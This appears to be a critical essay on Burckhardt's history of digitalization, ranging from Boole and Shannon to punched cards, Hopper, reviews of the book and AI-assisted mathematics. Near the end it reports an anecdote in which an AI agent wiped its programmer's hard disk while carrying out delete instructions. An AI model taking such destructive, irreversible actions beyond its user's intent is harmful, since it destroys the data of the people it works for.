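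A careful editor could repair that with a few words. The "population" is a worse problem because the law, read literally, rules out the proliferation that Burckhardt finds in it. Selecting the white sheep twice gives the same sheep as selecting them once. A second flock would be *x* + *x*, which Boole's algebra doesn't allow because it adds only classes that have no members in common.

Digital copies are exact for a different reason. Haigh (2023), in *Defining Digitalities I*, a historian's paper on what the word "digital" has meant, explains that a manufacturer may guarantee that a chip will treat anything between 2 and 5 volts as high and anything up to 0.8 volts as low. If a circuit sends a 1 as five volts and only three arrive, the chip still reads a 1 and can pass on a fresh five volts. Each step therefore removes the loss, whereas hiss builds up when one cassette is copied from another.

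A large enough disturbance can turn a 1 into a 0. Engineers guard against this by adding redundant symbols. In the simplest code, a sender transmits each 1 as 111 and each 0 as 000. If 101 arrives, the receiver corrects it to 111 by majority vote. Practical codes need far fewer extra symbols, but they also make valid messages different enough that a damaged one still resembles its original more than any other.

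To copy something exactly, the copyist must choose from a short list of symbols and ignore every other difference, but the list can have more than two symbols. Haigh points out that a handwritten 9 has the same value at any size. Anyone can copy a telephone number perfectly, although its digits go up to nine and most of them do not satisfy *x*² = *x*.

The formula can be defended better than Burckhardt defended it in Vienna. Boole's symbols stood for operations, so *x* can stand for cleaning up a signal. Cleaning a clean signal changes nothing, so doing it a hundred times has the same result as doing it once. In this case *x*ⁿ = *x* is true and explains why the hundredth copy is as good as the first, but it does not explain why people make so many copies.

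A defender could also reply that this criticism treats an image as a technical claim. The publisher calls the 2015 book a theology for the digital world, and theologians may use a formula as Leibniz used his medal. The image has some force, because once a song is a file, it makes little sense to ask which copy is the original, and a million copies are still the same song. But Burckhardt wants the formula to be more than an image. The description of his later essay *Going Viral!* calls *x* = *x*ⁿ the original formula of everything digital and the engine of a new order. The formula doesn't drive the copying, though, because that comes from cheap storage, fast networks and people who want the song.

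In *All and Nothing*, a review of the English edition for the Mathematical Association of America, Ackerberg-Hastings (2018) found that the book offered many complaints and few solutions, and thought it never cohered into the theology it promised. She noted that the philosophical analysis of the formula runs through the whole book and that its Boolean algebra is mostly the modern kind. Her review came out in June 2018, months before the short history, so it is not evidence about the later book.

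### From algebra to switches

The publisher's summary of the 2015 book also calls Boole's "all" and "nothing" the foundation of binary code. The work of Bacon and Leibniz shows that binary code was much older. Martin (2023), in *Ein Streifzug durch die Abstraktionsebenen digitaler Formen*, objects to the opposite mistake of crediting Leibniz's number system with what digital machines do. She argues that these machines work because engineers joined binary to mathematical logic.

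That took a long time. Babbage's decimal engine was older than Boole's algebra. The two men met at the London exhibition of 1862, according to a letter that University College Cork describes, but the meeting had no effect on the machine. In 1870 Jevons showed the Royal Society a machine he had built to draw logical conclusions. He thought it "quite as likely to be laughed at as admired", according to the Museum of the History of Science's *Victorian computation*, and he went back to economics.

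In 1937 Claude Shannon, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent a summer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. The company's telephone exchanges used thousands of relays, which are switches that open and close under electrical control. Shannon realized that Boole's algebra described these switches.

A closed switch, which lets current through, can stand for 1, and an open one for 0. (Shannon's notation reversed these, which makes no difference to the logic.) Two switches placed one behind the other let current through only if both are closed, so the pair behaves like the product *xy*. Two switches on parallel branches let current through if either is closed, which is the modern Boolean sum. A relay can also have a contact that opens when the others close, which gives "not".

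An engineer can now simplify a circuit on paper. Suppose a lamp lights if *x* and *y* are both closed, or if *x* is closed and *y* is open. That takes four contacts. But *y* is always either closed or open, so the expression reduces to *x*, and one contact is enough. Boole's law that *xx* equals *x*, which Burckhardt reads as a threat of proliferation, also lets the engineer remove parts from a telephone exchange. Two contacts of the same relay in series make *xx*, so one of them is redundant.

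One of Shannon's examples was a circuit for adding binary numbers. Adding two digits gives a carry of 1 only if both are 1, which is a Boolean "and". The digit left in the column is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, which takes a few more switches. A row of such circuits, each passing its carry to the next, can add 1 to 1101 and get 1110. Leibniz's binary arithmetic could now be treated as a special case of Boole's logic, and a machine could do both with the same parts.

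Haigh warns against giving the thesis too much credit. Others were trying to combine logic and circuit design at the time, and ordinary engineers took up Shannon's method only after years of refinement. Binary hardware did not depend on the thesis either. Zuse was already building his machine in Berlin, and George Stibitz at Bell Labs began a series of binary relay computers in the year of Shannon's visit.

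### Where the digital begins

Stibitz also supplied the word "digital". Haigh reports that in 1942 Stibitz commented on rival designs for a computer to aim anti-aircraft guns, and separated the "digital" ones from the "analog". The differential analyzer, then the best-known analog machine, represented quantities by the speed of spinning disks, and even a slight change in a quantity was supposed to change the speed. A digital machine worked with digits, as a child does with pencil and paper. Other engineers contrasted measuring with counting, or continuous with discrete, and "digital" became the standard term only towards the end of the 1940s.

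In this first sense, "digital" had nothing to do with binary and very little to do with electronics. In a 1949 *Scientific American* article that Haigh quotes, Harry Davis called the abacus the first artificial digital computing device and counted punched cards and Babbage's wheels as digital too. He also called the digital computer an "all or nothing" device, which sounds like Burckhardt's title, but Haigh corrects him by pointing out that a calculator wheel has ten stable positions. Automatic looms fell outside the original meaning because their cards did not represent numbers. People did not stretch the word to cover symbols of every kind until the 1950s, and Burckhardt needs that wider sense to include Jacquard in his story.

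The philosopher Sybille Krämer traces digitization much further back. *Cultural History of Digitisation*, an announcement of a lecture by her from Germany's civic education agency (bpb), summarizes her argument that digitization came from the signs people invented to describe and order their world, and that the alphabet is a prototype of a digital system. In *The Barb of the Digital*, Krämer (2025) finds an "embryonic digitality" in scholars' work with texts long before computers.

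Neither account leads naturally to 1746, because Nollet's monks used no alphabet and no digits. Haigh unexpectedly helps Burckhardt by arguing that nothing is digital in itself, and that people or machines make it so by reading it as one of a limited number of states. There doesn't have to be a written message, since a digital thermometer reads the weather. Burckhardt calls the monks sensors, and a monk who either twitches or doesn't gives a reading with two possible results. But a cook who checks whether water is boiling also reads digitally by this standard, so the standard gives no reason to start with the monks.

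Krämer's alphabet is more useful to Burckhardt. A scribe who sees a smudged *a* decides that it is an *a* and writes a clean one, much as a chip turns three volts back into five. Scribes also correct a wrong letter from the letters around it, because most strings of letters are not words. These habits made texts copyable long before electricity, and they explain exact copying better than *x* = *x*ⁿ does. Burckhardt, who calls the alphabet a machine, already had the material for that explanation.

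## From punched cards to artificial intelligence, and how the book was received

Nearly fifty years before Shannon matched Boole's algebra to switches, the American engineer Herman Hollerith used electricity to read punched cards. For the United States census of 1890, clerks punched one card for each person, and the position of each hole recorded a fact such as age or birthplace. An operator placed the card in a press and lowered spring-loaded pins onto it. Wherever there was a hole, a pin went through into a small cup of mercury, closing a circuit that moved the hand of a counter forward by one. Hollerith's company later became part of IBM.

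Penguin's free sample of Burckhardt's book ends with Galvani's frogs, well before the book reaches punched cards. The chapter titles and Horchert's review show whom he chose for the later chapters, and the passages she quotes or retells give some idea of how he wrote about them. She names Lovelace, Hollerith, Alan Turing, Douglas Engelbart and Steve Jobs, and says the story runs from Nollet to Elon Musk.

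### Turing's tape, Hopper's compiler and the mouse

Since 1990, Burckhardt had loosely used an idea that Turing defined exactly in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each symbol and internal state, a table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. He then showed that one such machine can imitate any other whose table is written on its tape.

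The same paper also describes the limit on what such machines can do. The usual modern version of the argument starts by supposing that some program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's own code. The second program would run forever if the result was "it stops", and stop if the result was "it runs forever". Either result would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

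Burckhardt's eleventh chapter is called "Amazing Grace oder wie man einen Computer erzieht" ("Amazing Grace, or How to Bring Up a Computer"). "Amazing Grace" was a nickname of Grace Hopper, an American mathematician and naval officer, and the rest of the title resembles that of her 1952 paper, "The Education of a Computer". According to the Royal Society's *Grandma COBOL's endlessly growing tree* (2026), people in the 1950s thought programming tedious and therefore left much of it to women. Programmers often copied the same pieces of code by hand and made mistakes. With Hopper's first compiler, a programmer wrote a short list of codes, each standing for a stored routine. The computer then did the clerical work of fetching the routines from tape, adjusting their memory addresses so that they fitted together, and producing the finished program.

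The next chapter is "Die Erfindung der Maus" ("The Invention of the Mouse"). Engelbart's mouse of the 1960s was a wooden block on two wheels set at right angles. One wheel registered side-to-side movement and the other back-and-forth movement, and the computer moved a marker on the screen to match. Jobs's company Apple introduced the device to a wide public with the Macintosh in 1984.

"Der Mann vom Mars" ("The Man from Mars") is presumably Musk, whose rocket company aims to settle Mars. The later titles are harder to match with people. The last chapter, "Von der Geistesgegenwart" ("On Presence of Mind"), uses the word *Geist* again, and the epilogue's year, 2046, is 300 years after Nollet's experiment. The publisher advertises a journey from electrified monks to artificial intelligence, and Horchert says that Burckhardt reaches self-driving cars. Neither reports what he wrote about artificial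 intelligence in the last chapters or the epilogue, so his views on it have to come from his later work.

### A favourable review

Horchert, who ran the technology section of *Spiegel Online*, reviewed the book in the March/April 2019 issue of *Internationale Politik* together with *How to Fix the Future* by the internet critic Andrew Keen. She found Burckhardt's account knowledgeable and clever but not a casual read, and warned that some passages might need a second reading. One of her examples is a sentence about adding atoms to silicon, though she notes that drawings of laughing silicon atoms just before and after it console the reader. She loved the illustrations and thought that readers who made the effort could come to share the inventors' enthusiasm, partly because Burckhardt tells so many anecdotes.

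Horchert also valued Burckhardt's discussion of harm. He describes punched-card departments in Nazi concentration camps, and she concludes that digitalization has sometimes served only particular people and powers, such as the governments and armed forces that often paid for the research. She quotes his remark that the computer "führt allerlei Gespenster mit sich" (brings all sorts of ghosts with it).

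This complicates Burckhardt's promise in the foreword that readers who know the history will stop seeing digitalization as a cold demon. He can keep that promise only in a narrow sense. The history may persuade readers that no alien power is behind digitalization, but the people behind it include the SS. Horchert uses this point against Keen, who wants to put people at the centre of the story. She replies that Burckhardt has done so, and that his book shows the results need not be good.

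Her main complaint is that both authors write about elites, pioneers, company bosses and activists, whereas she sees the internet as many parallel universes of users with different needs and enemies. A dissident may have to hide from the state, while someone else fears hackers or organized trolls. She would ask who will use any new technology, who will benefit from it and who will be used.

One review in a foreign-policy magazine is too little to show how critics or readers in general received the book.

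### Arsenic, a moth and the camp numbers

The sentence about silicon that Horchert quotes is wrong about arsenic. Burckhardt writes that a trivalent atom, "wie Aluminium, Arsen oder Bor" (such as aluminium, arsenic or boron), creates a hole when added to silicon. A silicon atom has four outer electrons, which it shares with four neighbours. Boron and aluminium have three, so one bond lacks an electron. A neighbouring electron can move into the gap and leave a new one behind it, so the hole travels through the crystal like a positive charge. Arsenic has five outer electrons. Four go into the bonds, and the fifth is free to carry negative charge. Arsenic forms three bonds in many compounds, which may explain the mistake.

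The mistake matters because a transistor needs both kinds of silicon. In one common design, a thin layer containing boron lies between two layers containing arsenic or phosphorus, and a small current into the middle layer allows a much larger one to flow through all three. A reader who is told only about holes cannot see how the device works. Burckhardt then announces that the transistor is born, but Bell Labs built the first one from germanium in 1947. Silicon transistors followed in 1954.

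The second passage is about Harvard's Mark II, an early computer built from relays. Horchert writes that the machine crashed when a moth got caught between a contact and a switch, and that removing faults has been called "debugging" ever since. The operators did tape a moth into their logbook on 9 September 1947, and wrote beside it, "First actual case of bug being found." But the joke works only if they already called faults bugs. Thomas Edison had used the word for small defects in a letter of 1878, and aircraft engineers were writing about "debugging" by 1945.

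In the third and far more serious passage, Burckhardt writes that the number tattooed on a camp prisoner's forearm was the "ID seiner Lochkartenvita" (the ID of his punched-card life), so that numbers died instead of individuals. He is right that camps had Hollerith departments. In 1944 the SS office in charge of the camps built up a central punched-card index of prisoners, mainly to allocate forced labour.

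Auschwitz was the only camp complex that tattooed its prisoners systematically. The SS began in the autumn of 1941 with Soviet prisoners of war, because it could not identify the dead once their numbered clothes had been removed. The tattoo was the camp's own registration number, issued in series as prisoners arrived. A clerk could copy it onto a punched card, but prisoners sent to another camp normally received a new number there, so it was a poor way to track someone between camps. The American journalist Edwin Black, who wrote *IBM and the Holocaust*, has argued that the Auschwitz number began as a punched-card number, but the way the SS issued the numbers fits ordinary registration better.

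Burckhardt's sentence is also wrong about most of the victims. The SS sent the majority of the Jews it deported to Auschwitz straight to the gas chambers, without registering them or giving them a number. His broader point about abstraction is sound for the registered prisoners, whom the SS did administer by number, and it doesn't depend on the link between the tattoo and the card.

### The heroes return

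Burckhardt had promised not to tell the usual story of heroes, but Horchert describes a parade of eccentric geniuses, clever scientists and brave pioneers, and says that these people *are* the history. She summarizes him as saying that new things could arise in the digital world only because somebody had a problem, a wish or a vision.

Haigh (2025) objects to histories of this kind in *Jenseits der Genies* ("Beyond the Geniuses"), the German edition of four of his essays. He criticizes the American journalist Walter Isaacson's bestseller *The Innovators* and does not discuss Burckhardt, but Isaacson and Burckhardt write about some of the same people. Lovelace, Turing, Hopper and Jobs also appear in the publisher's description of Isaacson's book.

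Haigh complains, in part, that Isaacson loses interest in a technology long before it changes anyone's life. Isaacson follows the programmable computer only into the early 1950s and the microprocessor only to the first model, in 1971. Academic historians pay much more attention to how people adopt and use machines. Haigh and Ceruzzi's *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021), for example, includes game consoles, digital cameras and smartphone apps. Haigh's complaint is close to Horchert's that the users are missing.

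Haigh is also tired of a plot he compares to a Marvel film, in which a forgotten woman of genius struggles against sexist men, invents something vital and loses the credit until an author rediscovers her. He agrees that women faced enormous sexism and did astonishing work. But he thinks the plot hides all the other women and forces the few it celebrates into a pattern made for great men, who had the qualifications, contacts and supportive spouses that women often lacked.

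Hopper is an example of what he means. Her nickname, "Grandma COBOL", links her to a business programming language that was developed in 1959 and 1960 and remained in use for decades. Its designers borrowed heavily from her earlier language FLOW-MATIC, but Mary Hawes had called for a common business language, and a committee that included Jean Sammet and Gertrude Tierney drafted it. The title "Amazing Grace" therefore suits a portrait of Hopper better than a chapter about the committee's work.

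The mouse raises the same difficulty. In the timeline of *The Innovators*, even Isaacson credits it to Engelbart and his colleague Bill English, who built the first one. Engineers at the German company Telefunken independently developed a similar device with a rolling ball, which the company offered with its computers in 1968. If two groups invent nearly the same thing within a few years, the idea was probably already in circulation, as it was when Kleist and the Leyden experimenters both discovered the Leyden jar. Such parallel inventions are good evidence for Burckhardt's "spirit of the machine", but a chapter about a lone inventor would leave them out.

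A popular historian still needs people for readers to follow. Haigh himself admires Tracy Kidder's *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981), about engineers building a minicomputer, because readers who care about the engineers will also read about their circuit diagrams. But Kidder shows a team at work, and Burckhardt's theory of the anonymous cathedral needs similar portraits that include the other builders. Going by Horchert's description, Burckhardt more often moves from one remarkable person to the next.

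### The man of the crowd

Burckhardt returned to the religious quarrel of the foreword in his later work. His *Über dem Luftmeer* (2023), the German original of *Above the Sea of Air*, describes a *Gesellschaftstriebwerk*, or social engine, a word that contains *Trieb*, the German term for a psychological drive. He means a collective psyche that exists outside individual heads, in a society's tools, institutions and ways of talking. His simplest example is a banknote, a printed sign that can take hold of a person's mind.

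Burckhardt thinks the computer has an even stronger hold. It looks like a magic mirror that can explain the present and predict the future, so people credit it with an intelligence far above any individual's. Artificial intelligence then becomes a collective phantasm that takes the place of a god. Haigh similarly compares the technology industry's promises of superhuman machines to the Rapture of Christian fundamentalists. *Maschinendämmerung* (Hayner, 2025) borrows Burckhardt's word *Weltherrschaftsmaschine* (world-domination machine) in describing how the modern world is becoming enchanted again.

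Burckhardt applied the idea to chatbots in *The Man of the Crowd*, a talk for his Substack newsletter, Ex nihilo. The title comes from Edgar Allan Poe's 1840 story, in which the narrator follows an old man through London and finds that he has no centre of his own and goes wherever the crowd is. Burckhardt says users of ChatGPT or Claude meet this man. The programs find patterns in what masses of people have written and give back a "stochastic self", a mediocre version of ourselves. He calls this pseudo-intelligence. In their note to *Post Mortem II*, Stanley and Burckhardt prefer the term "Reflective Intelligence".

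The mirror is a fair image for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human text. Developers then train the model further on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing working programs and valid proofs. Because this stage rewards what works, however rare it is in the text, the resulting model is poorly described as an average of the crowd.

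Burckhardt is more impressed in *Claude, mon ami*, an essay from late 2025 or early 2026. He describes programming with Claude, Anthropic's model, which in seconds wrote code that would have taken a professional two or three days. He felt less like a coder than like a manager with a staff of specialists. But Claude began each new session with no memory of the last and sometimes undid a solution it had already found, so he had it write a record of its work at the end of a successful session. He also kept telling it to prefer simple solutions and to build from small, reusable parts.

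Burckhardt's essay describes two disasters he had heard about from start-ups. In one, an experienced programmer working with Claude produced so much code that he lost track of it, damaged a critical module and lost his company customers. In the other, a programmer simulating security leaks had told his AI agent to delete things in certain cases, and it wiped his own hard disk. Burckhardt blames a magical relationship to the machine. He explains Geoffrey Hinton's warnings the same way, comparing Hinton to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. In the 1960s she confided in Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA as if it were a therapist, although she knew it did little more than rephrase her sentences.

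The comparison doesn't answer Hinton. The secretary credited a simple program with understanding that it lacked, whereas the agent in Burckhardt's story could delete a disk. The programmer may have trusted the agent too much, but the damage came from what it could do. Burckhardt's examples therefore support part of the worry he treats as a psychological symptom.

### An algorithm that people had not imagined

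Burckhardt ended his 2018 foreword by saying that our limit is human imagination, not the sky. A problem about networks can test that claim. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. It needs the cheapest set of links that joins them all, which mathematicians call a minimum spanning tree. One way to find it is to consider the links from cheapest to most expensive, keeping a link only if its two towns aren't already connected, directly or through other towns. If A to B costs 1, B to C costs 2 and A to C costs 3, the company keeps the first two links and drops the third. The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published the first method for solving this problem in 1926, after a question about the electricity grid in Moravia.

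Sorting is the slow part. With a million possible links, it takes roughly twenty comparisons per link, and that number rises slowly as the network grows. Computer scientists wanted a method whose number of steps per link stays below a fixed limit however large the network becomes. In 1995 researchers found a method that does this on average by making random choices. Whether a method could do it without randomness remained an open question for decades.

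On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with such a method. That month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited its main ideas to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. They wrote that these ideas were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

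Taken literally, Burckhardt's claim is wrong here. Specialists knew what they wanted, and they knew the rules and languages that the foreword says people must learn, but they lacked the idea until a machine supplied it. He could reply that people had asked the question and decided that the answer was worth having. That would support the publisher's claim that human wishes drive digitalization, but not the claim that human imagination sets its limit, since people had the wish for decades without finding the algorithm.

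The model had learned from generations of human mathematicians, so he could also say that the crowd was speaking through it. But none of them had found the method, and "mediocre" is the wrong word for it. Burckhardt's chicken flavouring from 1990 is a better comparison than his man of the crowd, because a machine that has learned mathematics can also produce variants that were not in the original.

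In *Claude, mon ami*, Burckhardt compares the machines to eager interns who serve an author's imagination, which he expects them to unleash. In the spanning tree case, the main ideas came from the model, and the researchers verified and simplified them.
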